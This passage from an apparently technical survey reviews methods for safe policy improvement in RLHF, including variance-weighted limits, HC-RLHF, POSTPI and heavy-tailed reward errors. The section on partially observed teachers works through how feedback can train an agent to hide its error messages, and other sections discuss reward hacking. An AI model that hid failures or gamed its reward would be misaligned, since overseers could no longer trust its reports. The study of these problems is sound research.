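where σ²(y) is the variance of the estimated reward for response y and ε is a constant that the designer sets. A change to a response with an uncertain reward uses up more of the allowance. Within this limit, the update that most increases the estimated reward changes each response's probability in proportion to

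(r(y) − c) / σ²(y)

Here c is an average of the rewards for the same prompt, giving more weight to those with lower variance. Subtracting c makes the changes add to zero and cancels any constant the reward model adds.

For the three actions, c is about 0.55. Of every 10 points of probability that A loses, about 9.3 go to B and 0.7 to C. This change has about a 6% chance of making things worse, slightly lower than if all 10 points went to B, because errors in B and C partly offset each other. An update that ignores the variances would take probability from both A and B, give it all to C, and have a 24% chance of making things worse.

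Banerjee and colleagues prove that no other weighting of this quadratic kind has a lower chance of harm. They treat the true rewards as fixed and the estimates as random, while the figures for A, B and C start from known estimates. The theorem covers only steps small enough that no response's probability reaches zero. Within that range, step size does not affect the chance of harm, as in the table above.

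The tests of these predictions used simulated problems with 50 to 1,000 actions and a uniform reference policy. The weighted limit produced a policy worse than the reference in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the unweighted limit. Subtracting the variance from the reward with λ = 1 did so in 20% to 33% of cases. Much larger steps violated the theorem's conditions. At 200 times the allowed radius, the weighted limit's predicted chance of harm was 0.8%, but the measured rate was 2.8%, and in one of 20 problems the weighted limit was riskier than the unweighted one.

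A language model has so many possible responses, most of them with tiny probabilities, that the theorem would allow almost no movement at all. The practical method, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), therefore uses (r − c)/σ² as the reward in ordinary PPO and keeps the usual KL limit. This combination loses the proof of lowest risk. The researchers fine-tuned two language models with an ensemble of 20 reward models and measured how often the result was worse than the reference according to a separate gold reward model:

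| Language model and KL limit | Ordinary PPO | Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 0.5 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, 8 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.5 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

In real training, a tighter KL limit does help, because the chance of harm from ordinary PPO rises sharply as the limit loosens. Full training runs go far beyond the small-step range, and a long run doesn't keep moving in its original direction. RAPO helped most with the larger language model. The variance penalty made almost no difference, unlike in Coste and colleagues' results, but they measured the final gold score, while this study measured the chance of falling below the reference.

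### A simpler version and its experiments

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, present a version for independent errors and prove that a policy under the weighted limit is no more likely to fall below the reference than one under an ordinary limit of at least the same size. In training, they multiply each response's KL penalty by the variance of its reward, which discourages the policy from shifting toward responses with uncertain rewards.

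They give the best policy for this penalty as

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / (β · σ²(y)) )

and compare it to the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to judge returns relative to risk. As printed, the formula depends on where zero lies. It strongly favours B over C in the three-action example, but if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, C becomes the favourite. The requirement that probabilities add to 1 puts a constant next to the reward, giving (r(y) − c)/(β · σ²(y)), and with that constant the choice of zero no longer matters. The error doesn't affect the experiments, which used the penalty directly.

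For each setting, the researchers trained 80 policies with the usual penalty and 80 with the weighted one. The smallest language model, GPT-2, used an ensemble of ten reward models, and a larger reward model served as the true reward. The weighted penalty reduced the share of policies worse than the reference from 29% to 5%. Average rewards did not differ significantly (0.31 and 0.34), so the benefit was greater consistency.

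The other six settings are weaker evidence about human feedback. A language model acting as the reward model gave each response a range of scores, such as 40 to 60. Training used a random number from that range, and the researchers defined the true reward as the range's midpoint. This guaranteed that the errors averaged to zero and that the variances were exactly right. The share of worse policies fell in all six, in the best case from 36% to 7%. The paper describes every reduction as statistically significant, but 80 policies per method are too few to establish three of them, one from 48% to 41% and two from 29% to 24%.

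### Giving uncertain responses less weight

Training many reward models is costly, and some newer methods estimate uncertainty with one. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose such a method, UARM, for a popular training algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and calculates

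advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. One overrated response can distort the advantages of the whole group. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, but a bad one, long and full of bold type and buzzwords, scores 20 and raises the group's mean to 9. The good answer therefore gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66.

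UARM trains the reward model to predict a range of possible rewards for each response. It then adjusts the ranges on held-out data until they contain at least 90% of the actual ratings, a technique called conformal prediction. A wide range indicates an uncertain reward. The algorithm converts the width into a noise variance for each response and subtracts the average noise variance from the group's variance to estimate the "signal" variance, the part due to real differences in quality. The new advantage is

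signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance) · (reward − group mean) / signal standard deviation

Suppose the long answer in the example has a noise variance of 100 and the other three answers have 1 each. The long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40, so it has much less influence on the update. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22. The method compares each response with the ordinary group mean, which the long answer's inflated score has raised, so training still discourages the good answer.

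Pan and colleagues tested how well UARM predicts ratings. On three datasets of rated responses, they selected the half with the narrowest ranges and compared the predicted rewards with the actual ratings. UARM did best on all three. On one dataset, for example, it explained 54.3% of the variation, compared with 52.7% for the best alternatives. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report no experiments that train a language model with it and leave broader tests of that kind to future work.

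The ranges also depend on the calibration data, which come from the same source as the reward model's training data, so the 90% guarantee covers only new responses from that source. During training, the policy moves towards responses that are rare or absent in the calibration data, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges may then become unreliable. If the reward model is confidently wrong about a new kind of response, as Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles were about lists, the range will be narrow and the response will keep almost all of its weight.

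## Testing a policy before accepting it, from 2019

An acceptance test checks the finished policy, whereas penalties and limits during training only make a harmful update less likely. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues ran their acceptance test on measured returns. With human feedback there is no measured return, so researchers have to test some other quantity, and the guarantee covers only that quantity.

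### The Seldonian framework

In 2019, Philip Thomas and others published the Seldonian framework, which extends the idea of a tested guarantee from returns to any behaviour a user can measure. The user supplies a function g, which is positive when a policy breaks a limit, and a tolerated failure probability δ. For a delivery robot, g might be the average number of collisions per day minus 0.1. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

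P( g(returned policy) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the random data the algorithm receives. The algorithm can also return "no solution found", which counts as acceptable by definition. An algorithm with only five records can therefore meet its guarantee by returning this result, and the user can keep the existing policy.

The usual design follows the 2015 method but applies the test to g. The algorithm returns a candidate policy only if an upper confidence bound on g, calculated from held-out data, is 0 or less.

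δ limits how often a run ends with a bad policy, which is not the same as the share of accepted policies that are bad. Suppose that in 100 runs the search produces 95 candidates just over the limit and 5 well within it. With δ = 10%, the test accepts nine or ten of the bad candidates and almost all the good ones. About two thirds of the accepted policies are then bad, although the guarantee holds. The test is only as useful as the search that supplies its candidates.

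### Safe RLHF

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. If someone asks for help with a dangerous activity, the most helpful answer may also do the most harm. A single reward model has to combine the two qualities into one number.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and others published in 2023, separates helpfulness from harmfulness. Labellers judge separately which of two responses is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harmfulness judgements train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. The language model then learns to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost at 0 or below, with a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy.

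This method doesn't guarantee that the true average cost is within the limit, because it makes no allowance for sampling error. If the measured average is exactly at the limit, the true average is above the limit about half the time, and more often if training has selected the policy for its good results on the same prompts used for the measurement.

An average can also hide serious harm. Nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 15 average −0.3, which is within the limit. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They replace the limit on the average with a separate limit for each prompt, so that a very safe response to one question cannot make up for a harmful response to another.

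### HC-RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues add a Seldonian test to Safe RLHF. Their method, High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (HC-RLHF), works as follows:

1. It fits a reward model and a cost model to the separate comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula for both.
2. It divides a set of prompts into two parts. On one part, it trains the language model to maximise reward minus a KL penalty, subject to a pessimistic limit on cost.
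3. The trained model responds to the remaining prompts, and the cost model scores the responses. A t-test turns these scores into an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is 0 or less, the algorithm returns the trained model, and otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Thomas and colleagues needed importance sampling because they could not run a candidate policy before accepting it. A language model can generate test responses without showing them to users, so HC-RLHF avoids the enormous importance weights that make importance sampling unreliable.

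The pessimistic limit in the second step is

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold of 0 or below that the user sets. K allows for sampling error, both in each small batch of training data and in the later test. Training tries many versions of the policy on the same prompts, and some will look safe by luck, so Chittepu and colleagues multiply the batch allowance by 4 and the test allowance by 2.

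Suppose a batch has 64 responses, the final test has 4,000, δ is 10%, and costs have a standard deviation of 3. K is then about 0.69, and training aims for an average cost of about −2.06 or lower when τ = 0. The final test only requires a measured average of about −0.06 or lower, so a policy that meets the training limit will pass easily.

To enforce the limit, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of the cost from each response's reward, and raises the multiple while the policy is over the limit. It also subtracts a term for the standard deviation. That term grows with the square of the distance between a response's cost and the average, even when the cost is below average. As a result, with the figures above, a response whose cost is more than about 8.7 below the average loses more reward from this term than it gains for being harmless.

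### An example of the test

A candidate's test responses have an average cost of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 3. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 10%, the upper bound is

−0.10 + 1.28 · (3 / √4,000) ≈ −0.04

The algorithm accepts the candidate. With 1,000 prompts, the bound is about 0.02, and the algorithm returns "no solution found".

Chittepu and colleagues also show how to replace the t-test with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires costs to lie within a known range. If that range were −20 to 20, the allowance for 4,000 prompts would rise from 0.06 to 0.68, and the candidate would fail.

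The printed algorithm compares the bound on cost with 0 for every choice of the threshold τ, but the definition of g subtracts τ from the average cost, so the two agree only when τ is 0. If τ is −4, the printed test would accept a policy with an average cost of −1, which is above the threshold.

### What the experiments found

To measure how often HC-RLHF returns an unsafe policy, Chittepu and colleagues ran it 30 times on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, with τ = 0 and δ = 10%. Each run used 1,000 randomly drawn training examples. All 30 candidates passed the test, and none was unsafe when scored on a large separate dataset.

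With thirty successes and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5% at 95% confidence, just below the 10% that the method permits. The pessimistic training had already made the policies safe, so the test never had to reject one, and the runs give little evidence of whether it would have caught a bad candidate.

A second experiment compared Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF at five thresholds, using a language model with 3 billion parameters, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples. The table shows whether each final policy met the threshold on a large held-out set:

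| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each entry in the table comes from one trial, so the table cannot show how often either method fails. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a user of Safe RLHF cannot reliably know in advance which thresholds it will meet.

Both experiments used the trained cost model to decide what was safe. For a more independent opinion, the researchers asked GPT-4 to compare responses from the 3-billion-parameter model:

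| Comparison | HC-RLHF better | Tie | HC-RLHF worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, against Safe RLHF | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness, against Safe RLHF | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Helpfulness, against the reference policy | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| Harmlessness, against the reference policy | 85% | 8% | 7% |

Each row covers 100 prompts. Both methods clearly improve on the reference policy. HC-RLHF's lead over Safe RLHF in helpfulness is unlikely to be chance. The evidence is weaker for its lead in harmlessness, the quality the method is meant to guarantee. If the two methods were equally harmless, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 6% of the time. On a smaller set of prompts about topics such as crime and privacy, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF 28% of the time and Safe RLHF 17%, and rated the rest as ties.

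### A guarantee about the cost model

HC-RLHF defines g as the policy's average score from the cost model, minus τ. The guarantee therefore applies only to that score, and it can hold for a policy that people would consider harmful.

Suppose the cost model assigns −2 to dangerous medical advice that people would score at 6 on the same scale. If 5% of the candidate's responses contain such advice, the candidate's average cost could be 0.30 by human scoring while the cost model puts it at −0.10. A larger test would only increase the algorithm's confidence in that estimate of −0.10.

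Splitting the prompts into training and test sets does not protect against this error, because the same cost model scores the responses to both. Training rewards responses whose cost this model underestimates, and those responses then pass the test for the same reason. *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* explains that training can exploit even a reward model that is accurate on its own training data.

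The limit of 0 has no fixed meaning either, because the cost model learns only from comparisons. Adding 1 to every cost would fit those comparisons equally well, but the candidate's average would rise from −0.10 to 0.90, and the candidate would fail the test. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's training that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. A designer could avoid the problem by testing the difference in cost between the new policy and the reference policy on the same prompts.

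People could also label the test responses directly. If they find no harmful responses among 45, the user can conclude with 90% confidence that fewer than 5% of the policy's responses are harmful. Lowering that figure to 1% takes 230 responses, none of them harmful. These guarantees don't require a cost model, but they depend on labellers recognising harm.

Even with a perfect cost model, the guarantee holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Suppose the average cost is −1 on ordinary prompts and 8 on attempts to obtain dangerous instructions. If such attempts make up 10% of the test prompts but 15% of the prompts after release, the overall average rises from −0.10 to 0.35. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may reword them to avoid detection, but they leave this problem to future work.

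### Testing against the true reward

Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, claim a stronger guarantee. Their algorithm, Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement (POSTPI), takes a set of preferences, an initial policy and a confidence level of 1 − δ. The probability that it returns a policy worse than the initial one under the true reward, which it never observes, is at most δ.

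POSTPI's guarantee is closer to what a cautious designer wants, because a high score from a reward model is not enough to satisfy it, and it compares the new policy with one already in use rather than with an arbitrary zero. Bayesian REX also calculates lower bounds from preferences, but these hold with a probability over possible rewards and depend on the designer's prior distribution. POSTPI instead limits how often the whole procedure fails.

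No algorithm can give such a guarantee without assuming something about the teacher. Suppose one teacher answers honestly according to a true reward r, and another has true reward −r but always reverses the answers. Both produce the same data. Any policy that improves on the initial one for the first teacher is worse for the second, and the algorithm is equally likely to return it for both. If the algorithm must avoid returning a worse policy to the second teacher with probability 1 − δ, it can return an improvement to the first with probability at most δ. The designer therefore has to assume that the teacher is not of the second kind.

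Testing whether people usually prefer the new policy would not be enough. Suppose the new policy's response has a reward 0.5 higher on 90% of prompts and 6 lower on the other 10%. Its expected reward is 0.15 lower than the initial policy's, yet under the Bradley-Terry model people prefer it about 56% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons, a test would typically show that people prefer the new policy, and the algorithm would accept it. To detect the large losses, the algorithm needs a teacher model that relates the strength of a preference to how consistently people express it.

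Tse and colleagues support their theory with experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, and report that POSTPI reliably provided the guarantee. An algorithm that always returned the initial policy would also provide it, so POSTPI's usefulness also depends on how often it finds an improvement.

### Falling back only where the evidence is weak

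An acceptance test keeps or rejects a whole policy. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead let a policy decline individual decisions and leave them to an expert or a trusted default. They study choices between two options, such as whether to give a patient a treatment, and learn from recorded outcomes rather than preferences.

In the paper's theory, abstaining earns the average of the two options' expected outcomes plus a small bonus p. If the expected outcome is 0.52 with treatment and 0.48 without, abstaining with p = 0.05 earns 0.55, more than either option. If the expected outcomes are 0.70 and 0.30, abstaining still earns 0.55, so treatment is the better choice.

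The algorithm has four steps:

1. It splits the data in half and finds the policy with the highest estimated value on the first half.
2. It collects all the policies whose estimated values are nearly as high, given the sampling error.
3. It changes each of these policies so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
4. It uses the second half of the data to choose the changed policy with the highest value, including the bonus.

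If the near-best policies agree about older patients but not about younger ones, the final policy can decide for the older patients and leave the younger ones to a doctor.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that the shortfall relative to the best policy that never abstains falls roughly in proportion to 1/(p · n), where n is the number of records. With no bonus, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall falls only in proportion to 1/√n. A hundred times as much data therefore lowers the limit by a factor of about 100 with a bonus, but only about 10 without one. The faster rate matters in practice only if the default is better than a random choice by at least p.

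The proofs also require that every patient had some chance of receiving each option, and that nothing missing from the records influenced both the choice and the outcome. When the probabilities of treatment are unknown, the algorithm can estimate them as well as the outcomes. Errors in one estimate then matter less if the other is accurate.

Sawarni and colleagues connect abstention to safe policy improvement, in which the default is the baseline policy. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* considers policy improvements only in parts of the environment that appear often in the data, much as SPIBB does with its threshold.

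Disagreement between policies, like disagreement between reward models, cannot reveal an error they all share. If patients' ratings replaced measured outcomes, and patients always overrated one treatment, all the near-best policies would recommend it and none would abstain.

### How often a test rejects a better policy

For HC-RLHF, the 30 trials contain no rejections, but that is because training aims so far below the limit. Without this margin, good candidates can fail often. Suppose a candidate's true average cost is −0.10, so it is acceptable, and individual costs have a standard deviation of 3. The test would reject it with these probabilities:

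| Test prompts | δ = 10% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59% | 90% |
| 4,000 | 20% | 59% |
| 16,000 | 0.2% | 3% |

When δ falls from 10% to 1%, the test needs about four times as many prompts to keep the rejection rate at 59%, and a little over twice as many to keep it at 20%. This is practical when a cost model scores the responses, but less practical when people do. In the test with 45 human labels, a policy with a true harm rate of 1%, well below the 5% limit, would fail 36% of the time.

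In the example with three actions, B has a 92% chance of being better than A. If those estimates came from held-out feedback, a test at 95% confidence would reject B and keep A, while a test at 90% would accept B. Both tests would reject C, which has the highest estimated reward. The designer's choice of δ therefore determines whether the agent improves at all. The designer can't make that choice from the data alone, because it depends on how much worse a bad update would be than a missed improvement.

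Repeated testing makes the choice harder, because the chance of an error adds up over the rounds. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the 2015 paper's limit on this chance over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. Thomas adds that the true limit may be lower, perhaps 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, but that nobody had proved this for rounds that share data. For ten rounds at δ = 10%, the two formulas give 100% and 65%. A company that retrains its language model every month, or trains a new candidate whenever one fails, has to divide the total error rate it will accept between the attempts. To keep the total at 10% over ten attempts, it would set δ to 1% for each, and the table shows how many more good candidates it would reject as a result.

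Some training methods check for improvement without accepting or rejecting a finished policy. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that checks after each update whether performance improved, and uses the result to strengthen, weaken or correct the training signal. The algorithm produced consistent gains on mathematics, programming and tool-use tasks. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that updates point towards improvement locally, which is a weaker claim than a limit on the probability that the policy gets worse.

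The harm from wrongly rejecting a policy depends on which policy stays in place. The Seldonian framework counts "no solution found" as safe whatever the user does next. In HC-RLHF, the natural fallback is the reference policy, and GPT-4 judged the new policy less harmful than that reference on 85 of 100 prompts. If the test had rejected the new policy for lack of data, users would have kept the more harmful one.

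## When the teacher model is wrong, from 2022

In the example with three actions, the reward model's estimate for C was uncertain, so several methods gave C less probability. Suppose instead that C's true reward is 0.30, the lowest of the three, but the model estimates it at 0.80 with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The estimates for A and B are correct.

With β = 0.2, the variance penalty lowers C's score from 0.80 to 0.794. If the reference policy chooses each action a third of the time, the new policy chooses C 63% of the time, just as it would without the penalty. The new policy's true expected reward is 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the reference policy. An acceptance test based on the same estimates would not prevent this drop, because under them the chance that C is worse than A is about 1 in 90,000.

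An ensemble whose members all share an error can produce such an estimate, and so can a teacher who consistently overrates C. Since 2022, researchers have examined how large these errors can become and which limits on the policy still work when the data doesn't reveal them.

### Small errors in the teacher model

No model describes human behaviour exactly. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model is good enough. They studied demonstrations rather than comparisons, but the learner still picks the reward that makes the data most probable. They measured the error in the teacher model as the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones.

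In the worst case, even a nearly correct model of the teacher can lead the learner to a very wrong reward. Hong and colleagues prove that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of recorded actions, there is a demonstrator who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small divergence in every state, but whose actions produce a large error in the inferred reward. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible value.

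In a version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers if her parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The only recorded choice is 0.9, so the learner infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. A θ below 0.001 then fits the recorded choice far better than a θ near 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, these people still pick a number inside it less than 0.1% of the time, and the divergence from the assumed model is only about 0.01.

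The habit has to fall exactly on the recorded action, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They exclude such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) · KL

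where c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve as the parameters change, and KL is the average divergence over the states the person visits. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Because the bound is on the squared error, the divergence has to fall to a quarter to halve the guaranteed error.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases. If a person discounts future rewards at γ₁ and the model assumes γ₂, the divergence is at most

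2 · |A| · R · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. With five actions, R = 1 and discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9, this gives 50, which allows almost any behaviour. The evidence that ordinary biases do limited damage therefore comes mainly from experiments.

In three small grids, simulated demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, or cared too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the demonstrators diverged from the learner's model of them. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad, where the learner had to infer the pad's position.

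Ten people then played a version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate their combined play, and tested teacher models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in different proportions. The inferred reward became more accurate as the share of human play increased. This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the model by adding the behavior it was meant to predict. A designer usually has to guess how to improve a teacher model, and cannot check the log-concavity condition for a person whose true policy is unknown.

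The default model, which assumes that people make noisy but rational choices, may also be far from correct. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated person was irrational with learners that always used the default model. Wrongly assuming the default model did much more harm than any differences between the kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes she can see both concludes that the distant reward is not much better.

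### Teachers who see only part of the behaviour

Even a teacher who judges well can mislead the learner if she didn't see everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a teacher who sees only some of the agent's behaviour, guesses the rest, and compares the returns she expects given what she saw. The learning system assumes that she saw everything.

In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The teacher sees only a log. Installing the driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the error message. If the log shows only the driver installation, the teacher cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or tried to install CUDA and hid the failure.

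Suppose she thinks each explanation is equally likely. The first would give a return of 1 and the second −5, so she values the log at −2. A log with a visible failure has a return of −4. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options have these average returns:

| After installing the driver | True return | Return as the teacher judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
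| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The learning system therefore trains the agent to hide its errors. This teacher is already quite suspicious, since she thinks half of such logs conceal a failure, but she would have to think more than 83% do before the system stopped rewarding the agent for hiding errors. Neither more feedback nor an ensemble of reward models would reveal the problem.

A more suspicious teacher can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so stopping is the best choice, but the teacher thinks the agent has hidden a failure in 90% of logs that show only the driver. She then values stopping at −4.4 and prefers that the agent try CUDA and log the result, which has a true return of −2.5. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is not hiding anything.

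Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that the teacher rates highest but that does not maximize the true return must show at least one of these problems when compared with a policy that maximizes the true return but that she does not rate highest.

### What remains ambiguous with a correct teacher model

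Even if the learning system knows exactly what the teacher saw and believed, it may not be able to determine the true reward from her answers. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. If the teacher thinks the two cases are equally likely, the system can learn only the average of their rewards from her answers. Rewards of 10 and 10 fit her answers, but so do 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors hidden. Under the second pair, trying to install CUDA with errors hidden has an average return of 8, compared with −1.5 with errors logged, so an agent trained on those rewards would hide its errors.

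More generally, the learner can add to the returns any pattern that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the teacher's beliefs for every possible observation. The predicted answers stay the same, so even unlimited data can't rule out the added pattern. In another example from Lang and colleagues, about installing a different package, the only such pattern is zero, so the answers determine every return up to a constant. They also prove that, in cases like this one, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

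Lang and colleagues gave a learner the simulated teacher's beliefs and tested it on four versions of these examples. It found the best policy in all but the CUDA case in the table above, while ordinary reward learning found it in none of the four. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the answers in that case also left the reward ambiguous.

A correct teacher model makes caution useful again. A cautious method can compare each policy with a baseline under every compatible reward and judge it by the worst result. If the baseline logs its errors, this method will not switch to hiding them, because hiding is worse under some of those rewards. But it will keep hiding errors if the baseline already does. The method also needs the teacher's beliefs about everything she did not see, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not form complete beliefs about complex environments.

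### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty does not depend on a teacher model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty offers protection when the teacher model is wrong depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

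A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward M and any divergence ε > 0, some policy has an average measured reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

The proof makes extremely high rewards slightly more common. Suppose measured rewards are at least 1 and the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³. The average reward is 1.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. A new policy can raise the probability of exceeding a threshold and otherwise behave as before:

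| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it, before | After | Gain in average measured reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.03 |

The penalty grows with the logarithm of how much more common a response becomes, while the reward grows in proportion to the threshold. With normally distributed rewards, a divergence of 0.03 could raise the average reward by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

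If these extreme rewards are errors and the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as the divergence approaches zero. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also does not apply, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β.

Light-tailed errors are less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues prove that if these errors are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit.

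These results show that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a target. Once the measured reward is very high, a policy can gain more by making its rare errors more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good.

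### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 random token sequences, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores for random sequences and Starling's scores for the chat model's texts looked roughly normal, with no sign of heavy tails. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous.

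Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high Starling scores. The highest-scoring one they found was about 1.9 above the chat model's average but extremely improbable. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward (the paper prints 0.026) at a KL divergence of 13.35. For these two reward models, the KL penalty would therefore strongly discourage this kind of exploitation. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and later reward models may behave differently.

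Light-tailed errors also don't explain the over-optimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2022, because such errors should not make the true reward fall if they are independent of it. Kwa and colleagues think the true reward probably fell because real errors depend on it.

They give an example in which the errors average to zero at every level of true reward. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses whose true reward lies between −1 and 1 receive a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored exactly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from responses in this middle range that received large positive errors. As a designer selects more strictly for high scores, the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit, because the middle-range responses most likely to get the highest scores are those with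 a true reward near 1. The paper incorrectly gives the limit as 0.

A designer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but this can cause problems when extreme rewards reflect real outcomes. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both exceed the cap.

### Limits on the states and actions the agent visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different limit on the policy and obtain a lower bound on the true improvement. They assume only that the measured reward has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that the baseline policy visits. Elsewhere, the measured reward can be wrong by any amount.

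Their measure of distance is the chi-squared (χ²) divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. An occupancy measure μ gives the share of time that a policy spends on each state and action, with later steps discounted. The divergence is

χ² = average over the new policy's behaviour of ( μ_new(s, a) / μ_baseline(s, a) − 1 )

Let G be the gain in true return over the baseline and G′ the gain in measured return, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the baseline. (Like Kakade and Langford, Laidlaw and colleagues multiply returns by 1 − γ.) They prove that

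G ≥ (1 / r) · ( G′ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

The measured gain must therefore exceed an allowance that grows with the distance from the baseline and shrinks as the correlation r increases, reaching zero at r = 1.

In the same three-action example, C's true reward is 0.30 and its estimate is 0.80. If the baseline chooses A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time, the correlation is 0.6, because the error about C affects so few decisions. Both standard deviations are about 0.056.

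| New policy | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Lower bound on the true change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.70 | 1.02 | +0.004 | +0.053 |
| 93% B, 7% C | 0.72 | 1.24 | +0.020 | +0.032 |
| Always C | 4.6 | 99 | −0.325 | −0.248 |

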